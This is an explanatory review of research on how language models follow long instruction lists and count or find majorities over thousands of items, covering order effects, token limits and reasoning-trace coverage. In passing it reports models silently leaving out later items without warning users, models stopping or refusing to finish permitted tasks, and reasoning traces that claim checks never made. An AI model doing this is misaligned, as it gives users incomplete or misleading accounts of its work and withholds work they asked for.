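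The scoring rule probably overstates omissions. It counts an error as an alteration if the report contains at least the first 80% of the keyword's letters. The paper gives "accountable" for "accountability" as an example of an alteration, but those words share only their first 9 letters out of 14, so the rule as stated would count this error as an omission. The primacy ratio combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether models drop late instructions more often or follow them less exactly.

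### Hard instructions first

The instructions in ordinary prompts differ from one another more than keywords do. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on sets of constraints that no single text could fully satisfy. The models met one simple yes-or-no constraint 92.7% of the time and one that required a precise count 1.1% of the time. Differences this large could easily be mistaken for an effect of position.

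Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested order and difficulty together. They added seven or nine constraints to tasks such as writing a story, and measured the difficulty of each type of constraint by how often models violated it. They then described each order by an index that compares every pair of constraints:

$$\text{CDDI} = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of constraints, $C$ is the number of pairs in which the harder constraint comes first, and $D$ is the number in which the easier one comes first. The index is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. With three constraints in the order hardest, easiest, middle, the harder constraint comes first in two pairs and second in the other, so the index is 1/3.

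The researchers ran 24,000 prompts with seven constraints each on each of six models, which generally performed best when the hardest constraints came first. Llama 3 8B followed 53.3% of its constraints in easy-to-hard order and 61.0% in hard-to-easy order. It satisfied all seven in only 2.0% of responses in easy-to-hard order and 3.5% in hard-to-easy order.

The advantage of appearing early in the prompt explains part of this. Hard-to-easy order moves the hard constraints towards the start, and Llama 3 8B's compliance with the response-language constraint, one of the hardest, rose from 28.2% to 67.1%. Compliance with the two easiest types, which moved towards the end, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. But compliance also rose for types near the middle of the difficulty ranking, such as keywords (from 68.6% to 77.2%), which an early advantage alone doesn't explain.

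Putting the hardest constraints first also worked best in conversations where the user added one constraint per turn and only the final response counted, but there models followed constraints better when they came late. With this order, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 70.7%. The largest gain was for content constraints, the easiest type, which now came late (from 16.6% to 87.2%). Compliance with length constraints, the hardest type, fell from 62.6% to 44.1% when they came early, perhaps because each later revision changed the length again. Putting hard constraints first is therefore useful in both settings, but this doesn't show that models always follow early constraints better.

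A test that doesn't control for differences in difficulty between positions can therefore exaggerate an early advantage or hide one. The order also changes the average score, so two benchmarks with the same constraints in different orders can give the same model different scores. IFScale uses similar instructions, which makes its primacy ratio less distorted, but its sampling equalizes keyword difficulty only between runs, so the thirds of one list can still differ in difficulty.

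### Rules for a text without meaning

Even when the keywords are equally difficult, adding instructions changes the task, because a coherent report has to fit all the words together. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) criticizes IFScale for this and uses a task that doesn't require coherence. The model receives a meaningless sequence of common nouns and a list of rules such as "replace lake with stone", and it must copy the sequence with the replacements made. Each replacement is right or wrong on its own, and no rule affects what another requires.

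The words and rules are in unrelated random orders, so a rule's position in the prompt is also independent of where in the response the model has to apply it.

Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, with 642,430 replacements. The model followed the first eight rules in a list about equally well, and later ones progressively less well. For rules 65 to 128, the log-odds of success were 1.05 lower than for the first, which would reduce a 95% success rate to 87%. Success did not recover at the end of the list, although the last rules are closest to the text. Rules at the same position also succeeded less often in longer lists. IFScale's accuracy figures can't separate this effect from the effect of position.

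Position in the response mattered more. Beyond a certain point, which came later in longer texts, each doubling of the distance from the start of the response lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 2.67, enough to reduce a 95% chance to 57%. In a third of the responses, the model lost its place and every later replacement counted as wrong, so part of this drop doesn't reflect a failure to apply the rules.

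### Newer models and realistic prompts

The best models can now follow 500 instructions on the keyword task. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran IFScale in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three models from the original study produced similar curves again, while several newer ones included all 500 words. Arize then extended the vocabulary to 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 instructions, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words when given 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at up to 5,000 instructions, apart from a dip at 4,000.

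The effect has disappeared at 500 instructions for these models, because a model that makes no errors can't do better on early instructions than on later ones. It might return at higher counts, but Arize did not analyze position there. Some failures at those counts would not reveal a position effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and declined to finish.

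Realistic instructions still cause failures at much lower counts. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three other models between 10 and 160 rules on matters such as word counts and opening phrases. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that met every rule. This is a strict standard, since a model with an independent 95% chance of following each of 80 rules would follow them all only 1.7% of the time. With 160 rules, Eliav also tried moving the whole list from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. This helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

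The most direct test of position among realistic instructions gave results that differed by model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) put up to 20 requirements for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts into a system prompt. They spread 21 types of requirement roughly evenly across the positions. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early requirements more reliably, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral did better on late ones.

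If anything, the design favors finding an early advantage, because early positions occur in prompts of every length, while late positions occur only in longer prompts, where compliance is generally lower. This makes the second group's late advantage more convincing. Claude and Gemini also had a spike at position 19 and a sharp drop at position 20, but only about 200 of the 4,000 prompts have 20 requirements, so a few more hard requirements in last place could produce such a drop.

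Claude Code, a programming agent, reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested one rule at five positions in a realistic 250-line file of this kind. The rule was to begin every new or changed function with a certain comment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 67.7% of the time when the rule was at the top, 63.2% to 64.0% at the three middle positions, and 61.8% at the bottom.

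With about 500 functions per position, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points on average, so the measured gap of 5.9 points is no evidence of a position effect, though it doesn't exclude one either. McMillan states that the data rule out effects above about 6 points, but the margin of error is 5.9 points on either side of the measured difference, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0 to almost 12 points.

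Compliance depended more clearly on how much code the agent had already written. On average, each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%, though the decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan found this pattern while exploring the data, so it needs a separate test. It does agree with Kutomanov's result that position in the response can matter more than position in the list.

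## Counting over up to 2,000 texts

A count depends on every text in the prompt, but it is a single number, so a wrong total doesn't show which texts the model missed. In their March study, Chen and colleagues gave sixteen models lists of 2 to 2,000 items and asked for one count or sum per list. The items in their eight tasks are ones that models almost always get right one at a time:

| Items | What the model has to report | Average words per item |
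|---|---|---|
| Numbers | How many are odd | 1 |
| Arithmetic problems | The sum of all the answers | 4.7 |
| Sentences | How often they name a person | 16.0 |
| Tweets | How often "women" occurs | 17.3 |
| Film reviews | How many are positive | 18.7 |
| Paragraphs with the word "apple" | How many mean the company | 31.4 |
| Paragraphs in four languages | How many are in English | 55.8 |
| News articles | How many are about technology | 371.4 |

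*The tasks in the March study by Chen and colleagues.*

### Counting positive reviews

The film-review prompt begins with instructions to count the positive reviews and return a brief explanation and a whole number in a fixed format. The numbered reviews follow. In a three-review example, two are negative (one reads "One of the worst movies of the year") and the third praises a film's "crisp storytelling", so the correct answer is 1. With 2,000 reviews, the list is about 37,000 words long.

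Chen and colleagues used only strongly positive and strongly negative reviews. They had nine of the sixteen models label 2,500 of these reviews one at a time and kept the 96.4% that all nine got right. The other seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were not part of this check but generally did better on the multi-item prompts. A program that sent the reviews one by one to any of the nine models and added up the labels should get practically every total right.

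For each list length, they drew five random sets of reviews. A run succeeded only if the total was exactly right.

Across all eight tasks, success fell slowly at first. Every task except arithmetic stayed above 60% with fewer than 50 items. Success dropped noticeably for all models above 200 items. No model exceeded 40% at 1,000 items, and all were below 20% at 2,000. GPT-5 had the best average, 81.8%, but most of the lists had 200 items or fewer, which raised the average.

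An exact total is an unforgiving measure, however. *The Position Curse* reports that a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters made no mistakes when counting the items in short lists, and *The Position Curse* (2026) tested lists of up to 20 items. With longer lists, small error rates add up. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes counting as $N$ steps that each fail independently with probability $\gamma$, which gives a chance of

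$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

that every step succeeds. If a model mislabels one review in 1,000, it labels a whole list correctly 82% of the time with 200 reviews but only 14% of the time with 2,000. The total can still be right if a false positive cancels a false negative. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, this raises the chance of a correct total for 2,000 reviews to about 31%. An error on one review in 500 would lower it to about 21%. A collapse in exact totals can therefore come from a low, constant error rate, with no position worse than any other.

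### Where the totals go wrong

In another version, Chen and colleagues had the model write a verdict for each item before giving the total. They used only twelve of the models to limit costs. With more than 100 items, runs with both wrong verdicts and a wrong total made up roughly 25% to 45% of failures. Answers that a program could not read became much more common above 200 items and reached nearly 30% at 2,000.

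The limit of 20,000 output tokens probably caused some of those unreadable answers. With 2,000 items, a model has ten tokens per item for the item's number, the verdict, the punctuation and any reasoning. A higher limit might have made the collapse less severe.

The models failed in different ways. In runs where Grok 4 Fast got any verdicts wrong, it got 117 wrong on average, far too many to be occasional slips. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.5 in such runs, which made up only 13.4% of its total. When asked for only a total count, it failed 62% of the time. The two versions of the task aren't fully comparable, but the difference suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash had more trouble keeping count than judging the items. For a model like this, it would help to have the model write the verdicts and a program add them up.

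In 171 of the 4,620 runs (under 4%), the model gave verdicts for only the first items and left out the rest. Nearly all of these runs had 500 items or more. There were 1,260 runs of that size, so this happened in roughly 13% of them. Only 27 of the 171 responses suggested working in batches, and 19 of those 27 came from GPT-5 Nano. Most of the other 144 didn't warn the user that the list was too long.

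These omissions are a clear position effect, since items near the end of the list get no verdict. They probably have more to do with writing a long answer than with reading a long prompt. Qwen3-Instruct and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never left items out, so a long list doesn't make omissions inevitable.

### Item count and prompt length

Adding items also lengthens the prompt, so the decline could come from the number of items or from the length. In the padding test mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues more than doubled the average length of the items, and success rates changed little. The padding was simple sentences such as "The grass is green", repeated seven times between markers labeling them irrelevant. Placing it before, inside or after each item made little difference. Text like this is easy to ignore, though, so the test shows less about prompts in which the items themselves are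 long.

A rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the real texts, it was −0.61 between success and item count, and −0.37 between success and prompt length. These two figures are hard to compare because the tasks differ so much. For example, 100 news articles and 2,000 film reviews both come to about 37,000 words, but classifying an article is a different task from classifying a review.

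A fairer comparison holds the number of items fixed. Chen and colleagues added sets made up of the longest and the shortest texts, then correlated success with prompt length separately for each item count. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.12, and none differed significantly from zero. With two items, almost every answer is right, so length can make little difference. But the correlation was also close to zero with 100 and 200 items, where failures are more common.

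Length can matter more when the model has to find the items first. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, models counted up to 20 target items hidden in longer passages. Reasoning made the models more accurate at large counts, but their accuracy still fell as the passages grew. In the lists that Chen and colleagues used, every item is numbered and relevant, so the model doesn't have to search.

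Because only long lists have late positions, the effect of item count can look like a position effect. Suppose a researcher pools results from equal numbers of 20-item and 200-item prompts. The model labels 98% of items correctly at every position in the short lists and 90% at every position in the long ones. In the pooled data, accuracy is 94% at positions 1 to 20 and 90% from position 21 onwards. This looks like a 4-percentage-point primacy effect, although position has no effect in either kind of prompt. Padding the short lists to the same token count as the long ones wouldn't solve the problem. The researcher has to compare positions within prompts that have the same number of items.

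### What two random shuffles can show

Chen and colleagues ran the shuffle test mentioned earlier on one of their five sets for each task and list length. As the lists grew, success rates declined in almost the same way for the original order and the two shuffles. Chen and colleagues infer that order has little effect on overall performance.

The test shows that the decline wasn't due to one unlucky arrangement. To measure how often a model counts 500 randomly ordered reviews correctly, a single random order per set is probably sufficient if there are enough sets.

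Comparing two random shuffles of the same sets can't show that the model treats all positions equally, because any model has the same expected success rate on both. Even a model that always left out the end of the list would fail about equally often in every random order.

The reported totals contain more information than the success rates. Let $x_p$ be 1 if the review at position $p$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, and suppose that the model's total $\hat{c}$ is, on average, the weighted sum $\sum_p w_p x_p$. Over many random shuffles of one set,

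$$E[\hat{c} \mid x_p = 1] - E[\hat{c} \mid x_p = 0] = w_p - \bar{w}_{-p}$$

where $\bar{w}_{-p}$ is the average weight of the other positions. If the total tends to be lower when a positive review stands at position 180 than when it stands elsewhere, the model gives that position too little weight.

Measuring the effect of position by shuffling the list takes a lot of data. Suppose a list has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, the model gives the last third a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, and its totals also vary by about 5 for other reasons. Even after pooling all the positions in the last third, a researcher would need at least 200 shuffles to detect the difference. Sorting the texts by label is far more efficient because it moves all the positive reviews together. Chen and colleagues sorted texts this way in October and found large changes in models' answers.

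In *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), models received 50 short factual sentences drawn from Wikipedia, and the researchers measured how much each part of the list contributed to the answers. The first quarter contributed most and the last quarter least. Shuffling the sentences shifted this distribution by only about 5%, so their original order wasn't the cause. Position still mattered, because the models continued to neglect whichever sentences came later.

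The inference about order is therefore safe only for lists in random order, and many real lists aren't random. A company may export its reviews sorted by date or star rating, which can group positive reviews in one part of the prompt.

### Oolong

The benchmark Oolong also asks for totals over many short texts. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, built its synthetic part from ten classification datasets, such as news headlines and app reviews, and gave each text a date and a user ID. Some questions ask for a count or the most common label. Others ask about particular users, or about changes over time. If the correct number is $y$ and the model answers $\hat{y}$, it scores

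$$0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$$

so an answer that is off by one earns 75% of the credit, and an answer that is off by ten earns about 6%.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

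*Scores out of 100 on the synthetic part of Oolong, by prompt length in tokens, from Bertsch and colleagues.*

Prompt length and item count rise together here, so the averages by length don't show which of the two lowers the scores. A prompt of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,500 app reviews, but just over 300 of the longer film reviews.

Mislabeling explains only a small part of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label next to each text, four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains weren't consistently larger in longer prompts. These results and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the March study suggest that the main difficulty is selecting and adding up the items. The question's position may also contribute. Oolong gives the question only after all the texts, so that several questions can share a cached prompt. Liu and colleagues found that stating the question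 both before and after the data made lookup far more accurate, at least for older models.

Many of the low scores come from missing answers. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56.3% of the reasoning traces that Bertsch and colleagues examined, apparently because it tried to label every text and ran out of tokens. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 often refused. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. A refusal scores zero, but it gives the user a warning, which most of the incomplete answers in the March study lacked.

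Oolong provides no direct evidence on position, because Bertsch and colleagues didn't move items to different places and compare the results. Its second part, which uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, includes questions about the first and the last spell that players cast in an episode. Comparing scores on the two kinds of question would give a rough test of position, but the published results combine them in one category.

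### Splitting the list

If long lists cause the errors, one remedy is to divide them. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model to pass parts of a document to copies of itself, each of which could read at most 8,000 tokens. To count items, each copy at the lowest level counts those in one short section, and the copies above it add the counts together.

On newly generated Oolong questions, GPT-5.4 scored 71.8% with documents of 10,000 tokens and 47.9% with documents of 320,000. The small model fell from 60.6% to 47.0% and roughly matched GPT-5.4 on documents of more than 40,000 tokens. Sandlund used only 30 questions per length, so differences of a few points between the two models mean little. GPT-5.4 scored 95.4% at both lengths on RULER, a benchmark made up largely of needle tests, so a good score on finding one item evidently doesn't guarantee a good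 score on counting many.

A larger comparison in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) used 199 Oolong questions with up to 4 million tokens of text. A model given the whole document in its prompt scored 59.2%, and a coding agent scored 71.8%. Splitting the text keeps every item in a short list, so no item is the 1,900th in its prompt. But Sandlund found that mistakes in labeling and in merging the tallies still accumulated as documents grew.

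## Finding the majority label when the order is rearranged

A model can make many mistakes and still identify a clear majority, whereas one mistake can make an exact count wrong. Chen and colleagues' March study left open whether the collapse in exact counts would carry over to less exacting tasks, such as finding a majority. In October, they gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 items and asked only which of two labels was more common. They arranged the same items in seven different orders, which should not change the answer.

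The five tasks are again easy one item at a time. In each task, the model has to decide which of two labels is more common in a list where 1,100 items have one label and 900 have the other. School mathematics problems are labelled by whether the answer is odd or even, short texts by whether they name a person or a place, tweets by whether they contain the word "the" once or several times, phrases from film reviews by sentiment, and uses of "java" by whether the word means the island or the programming language. The instructions come before the items, so the model already has the question when it processes the first one.

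A margin of 200 items is hard to lose by accident. Suppose a model labels each item correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The number of items to which it gives the majority label is then, on average,

$$1100 \times 0.9 + 900 \times 0.1 = 1080$$

with a standard deviation of about 13.4. The answer is wrong only if this number falls to 1,000 or below, six standard deviations under the average, which happens about once in a billion lists. Even a model that got only 60% of the labels right would name the correct majority about 81% of the time. Neither figure depends on the order of the items, so scattered mislabeling can't explain an accuracy that changes with the order.

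### Seven orders of the same items

With 20 items, the same 55% share gives 11 items with the majority label (A) and 9 with the minority label (B):

| Order | Example with 20 items | Where the majority stands among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | BAABABBAABABAABBABAA | Anywhere |
| Majority-first | AAAAAAAAAAA BBBBBBBBB | 1 to 1,100 |
| Majority-last | BBBBBBBBB AAAAAAAAAAA | 901 to 2,000 |
| Majority-edges | AAAAAA BBBBBBBBB AAAAA | 1 to 550 and 1,451 to 2,000 |
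| Majority-middle | BBBBB AAAAAAAAAAA BBBB | 451 to 1,550 |
| Soft-majority-edges | A ABABABABABABABABAB A | Surplus at 1 to 100 and 1,901 to 2,000 |
| Soft-majority-middle | ABABABABAB AA ABABABAB | Surplus at 901 to 1,100 |

*The spaces only mark the blocks. In the two soft orders, the labels alternate except where the surplus majority items stand.*

Chen and colleagues drew three sets of items for each task and ran each order twice, with a different label in the majority each time. That gives 30 runs per model for each of the six structured orders. They shuffled the random order three times, which gives another 90 runs and brings the total to 270 per model.

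Switching the majority label controls for a model's preference for one label. A model that answered "positive" to every list of film reviews would be right half the time in every order, so such a preference alone can't produce a gap in accuracy between orders.

### Accuracy in the best and worst orders

All fifteen models had gaps of at least 40 points between their best and worst orders:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Invalid outputs | Gap if invalid counts as wrong |
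|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 40.0 | 1.1 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.6 | 50.0 | 88.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.0 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0 | 43.5 | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0 | 90.0 | 2.2 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
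| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 6.7 |

*Accuracy and invalid outputs in percent, gaps in percentage points, for ten of the fifteen models, from Chen and colleagues. The first two columns leave out invalid outputs.*

Llama 4 Maverick's overall accuracy was 61.0%, with a gap of 90 points between its best and worst orders. It must therefore have scored at least 90% in the best order and at most 10% in the worst. A model that mostly guessed between two labels could have a similar overall accuracy, but it would score about 50% in both orders. In its worst order, Llama 4 Maverick gave the minority label, or reported a tie, almost every time. GPT-5.4 nano had a lower overall accuracy, 58.1%, and a gap of 70 points.

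Models generally did best when the majority came first. Accuracy was often lower than in random order when the majority came last, and especially when it came in the middle. The middle was the worst position for more than half of the models.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of items from 100 to 2,000 and the majority's share from 55% to 90%. The order effect appeared even with 100 items. As lists grew longer and more evenly split, accuracy generally fell in the majority-middle and majority-last orders but stayed fairly steady in the majority-first order. They used only one set of items per task here, so each model had ten runs per structured order at each combination of length and share. The pattern pooled over thirteen models is therefore better supported than any one model's result.

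### A model that reads only the first 200 items

A majority task can reveal a weakness that random shuffling hides. Suppose a model labels the first 200 of 2,000 items perfectly, ignores the rest, and reports whichever label is more common among those 200. If it had to give the exact number of majority items, it would multiply its count by ten.

| Order | Majority items among the first 200 | Majority label | Estimated count (correct: 1,100) |
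|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 110 | Right about 92% of the time | Right about 6% of the time |
| Majority-first | 200 | Right | 2,000 |
| Majority-edges | 200 | Right | 2,000 |
| Soft-majority-edges | 150 | Right | 1,500 |
| Soft-majority-middle | 100 | Tie, so wrong | 1,000 |
| Majority-middle | 0 | Wrong | 0 |
| Majority-last | 0 | Wrong | 0 |

In random order, the number of majority items among the first 200 has an average of 110 and a standard deviation of

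$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 \times \frac{1800}{1999}} \approx 6.7$$

The model is right whenever at least 101 of the first 200 items have the majority label, which happens about 92% of the time. These items are in effect a random sample of the whole list. Reshuffling the list just draws another sample, with the same 92% chance of a correct answer.

An exact count is a poor test for the opposite reason, because success rates are near zero and the gap between orders can't be large. The model's estimate is right only if exactly 110 of the first 200 items have the majority label, so it is rarely right in random order and never right in the structured ones. If the model instead reported its count for the first 200 items, it would be wrong in every order.

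Averaged over the 270 runs in the study's design, the invented model would score about 64%, close to the accuracy of several real models. With random orders only, it would score 92%, so a single accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of orders in the test. The similar scores don't show that the real models read only 200 items.

Reading only the start can't be the whole explanation. A model that stops partway must read more than 900 items to get the right answer in the majority-middle order, and more than 1,800 in the majority-last order. Such a model should never do worse with the majority in the middle than at the end. More than half of the real models did worst with the majority in the middle, so many of them probably also use items near the end. The effect at 100 items also suggests another cause, because a model that stopped at item 200 would have read all of them.

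### Could chance produce the gaps?

Each model has at most 30 runs in each structured order. If a model were right 60% of the time in every order, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 24 points, and a gap of more than about 37 points one time in twenty. Both figures are probably a little too high, because the random order has 90 runs and all seven orders use the same items.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 40-point gap is much stronger evidence than its size suggests, because accuracies near 80% vary less by chance. For this model, chance alone would produce a gap above about 29 points only one time in twenty, and the measured gap was 40 points in each of the three sets of items. The evidence for gpt-oss-120b is weaker because the mathematics lists were too long for its context window, which left about 24 runs per order. With that many runs, the one-in-twenty threshold is about 41 points,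 and the model's gap was only slightly larger, at 43.5.

The consistent direction of the gaps is harder to attribute to chance. The majority-first order generally did best across models from several developers, whereas if noise caused the gaps, the best order would vary randomly from model to model.

In a later part of the same study, Chen and colleagues kept the blocks of each structured order for the person-or-place and film-review tasks but shuffled the items within them in 50 different ways. With three sets of items and two majority labels, this gave 600 runs per order across the two tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right every time when the majority came first and almost never when it came in the middle or last. The runs aren't fully independent because they reuse a few item sets, but noise could not plausibly explain a difference of almost 100 percentage points.

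A similar early advantage appears when models weigh evidence for a claim instead of counting labels. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a test that placed one strong piece of evidence at different positions in an otherwise identical prompt. The models' stated probabilities generally moved further when that evidence came first. In two pairs of models, written reasoning reduced this advantage by about 0.5 decibels. On the usual decibel scale for odds, that is a factor of about 1.12, which would move a probability of 50% to about 53%.

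### Runs without an answer

The main accuracy figures leave out every run that produced no readable answer in three attempts. This affects some models far more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 30 valid runs out of 270 and MiniMax M2.7 about 13, so their gaps of 50 and 100 points are almost uninformative. Chen and colleagues dropped both models from their later analyses.

Excluding these runs could also distort the results for other models. As in the March study, all output had to fit into 20,000 tokens. A model that tries to label every item may run out of tokens, and the study then drops the run, whereas a model that looks at 25 items and guesses still gives a valid answer. Shortcuts may therefore be more common in the valid runs than in all runs.

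Counting every invalid output as wrong still leaves twelve of the fifteen models with gaps of at least 40 points. The exceptions are gpt-oss-120b, with a gap of 33.3 points, and the two models that almost never finished. Invalid outputs also depended more on the combination of model and task than on the order, so leaving them out shouldn't systematically favor one order.

The models weren't all scored the same way. Qwen3.6-Plus has separate token limits for reasoning and answering, so it had to answer even when it ran out of reasoning tokens. This happened in 14% of its runs, and 56.4% of those answers were right, compared with 78.4% for the rest. If another model had run out of tokens while reasoning, the run would have counted as invalid.

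To test the effect of the token limit, Chen and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 100,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Its share of invalid outputs fell from 33.7% to 1.1%. Accuracy over all runs rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, almost entirely because more runs produced an answer. Among valid runs, accuracy went from 75.5% to 74.2%, and the gap narrowed from 61.7 points to 50.0. The token limit therefore caused most of this model's invalid outputs but can't account for most of its order effect. The same test has not been run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or MiniMax M2.7, which lost far more runs.

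### Items mentioned in the reasoning

Four of the models produce reasoning traces that can be read in full, and Chen and colleagues read all 222 that led to a valid but wrong answer. The prompt included an instruction to classify each item independently, but in 72% of these traces the model mainly went through consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200.

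They then searched all the traces for item numbers, including those that led to correct answers, and calculated what share of the 2,000 numbers appeared at least once:

| Model | Valid runs | Traces with under a quarter of the items | Traces with every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 162 | 132 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 211 | 201 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 179 | 132 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 270 | 206 | 9 |

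*Coverage of the 2,000 items in reasoning traces, from Chen and colleagues.*

Models mentioned roughly the first 200 items most often. Mentions then declined, with a slight rise over the last 100 items. Mentions also peaked sharply at multiples of 50 and 100, because models often sampled the rest of the list at regular intervals.

Some traces show a model answering wrongly because it checked only part of the list. In one majority-edges list, gpt-oss-120b listed the first 550 items, which named people, and then a few of the places that followed. It assumed that the remaining 1,450 items were mostly places too and answered "location". It never mentioned the second block of 550 people at the end.

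The soft orders led to a different error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled the first 500 items of a soft-majority-middle list one by one and found that the two senses of "java" alternated. It then checked the last 100 items, found the same alternation and reported a tie. The 200 surplus items were between positions 901 and 1,100, which it hadn't checked.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did sample that region in a mathematics list. It had inferred from the first 40 answers that they alternated, but the answers at positions 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100 all broke that pattern. Its trace still continued with "The pattern holds" and concluded that there was a tie.

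Strict alternation over hundreds of items would be very unusual in real data, and it is not absurd to guess that the pattern continues. The errors in the soft orders are therefore weak evidence of how often models would fail on ordinary lists. Long blocks of one label, as in a sorted export, are more realistic.

Coverage was nearly complete for lists of 100 and 200 items but averaged less than 20% for lists of 2,000. This helps explain why the order effect grew with list length. It doesn't explain the effect at 100 items, unless that effect came mainly from the nine other models, whose reasoning Chen and colleagues could not examine in this way.

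Greater coverage also came with only a small gain in accuracy. With 100,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mentioned every item in 117 of its 267 valid runs, and 77.8% of those runs gave the right answer. When it mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items, 70.3% did. The 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance, and the two groups of runs may contain different mixes of orders. If every mention reflected a real attempt to label the item, about one in five complete passes still ended in a wrong answer.

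Other research suggests that longer reasoning doesn't reliably correct a wrong aggregate. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 traces that ended in wrong counts and concludes that long working doesn't correct a count that has collapsed. Bertsch and colleagues found that high rather than low reasoning effort helped GPT-5-nano on Oolong in short prompts but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

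Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence of what a model did with each item. A trace can contain an item's number without any judgment of the item, and a number in the solution to a mathematics problem can match an item number by chance. When a model discusses a group of items together, it may leave out most of their numbers. A model can also use an item without mentioning it, since it processes the whole list before it starts writing its reasoning.

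*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when that answer appeared in their written reasoning. The two times often differed, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had settled on an answer. A reasoning trace that covers 200 items may therefore describe a decision the model had already made from fewer items, or from different ones.

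### Attribution by position

Gradient-based attribution estimates how much small changes to a model's internal representation of each item would affect its answer. Chen and colleagues applied a simple version, called Input × Gradient, to Gemma 4 26B A4B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all answering without written reasoning. The main analysis covers the person-or-place and film-review tasks.

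The calculation starts from a score $S$, the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible labels. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding $E_t$. The gradient of $S$ with respect to $E_t$ shows how quickly the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. If item $i$ consists of the tokens $T_i$, its raw attribution is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{|T_i|} \sum_{t \in T_i} \left| E_t \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial E_t} \right|$$

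Dividing by the number of tokens prevents long items from scoring higher merely because they are long. Each item's value is then compared with the average over all $N$ items:

$$R_i = \frac{N u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

An item with $R_i = 2$ has twice the average attribution. If position had no effect, $R_i$ would be close to 1 at every position once the differences between individual items averaged out.

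In all three models, attribution was below average across much of the middle of the list. It rose most near the end in both Gemma models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was highest near the start, with a smaller rise at the end.

These profiles fit the accuracies fairly well. The Gemma models did better with the majority last than with the majority in the middle, as expected if items near the end had more influence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost always failed in both orders, which fits its stronger emphasis on the start. The profiles therefore offer a reason why accuracy is so often lowest with the majority in the middle. The hypothesis that models read only the beginning of the list can't explain this.

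But the position profile alone doesn't predict whether the model will answer correctly. On the mathematics and "the" tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct again had high attribution near the start, yet its accuracy varied much less between orders. Profiles also hardly changed with the majority's share, although accuracy was often lower when the labels were more evenly split.

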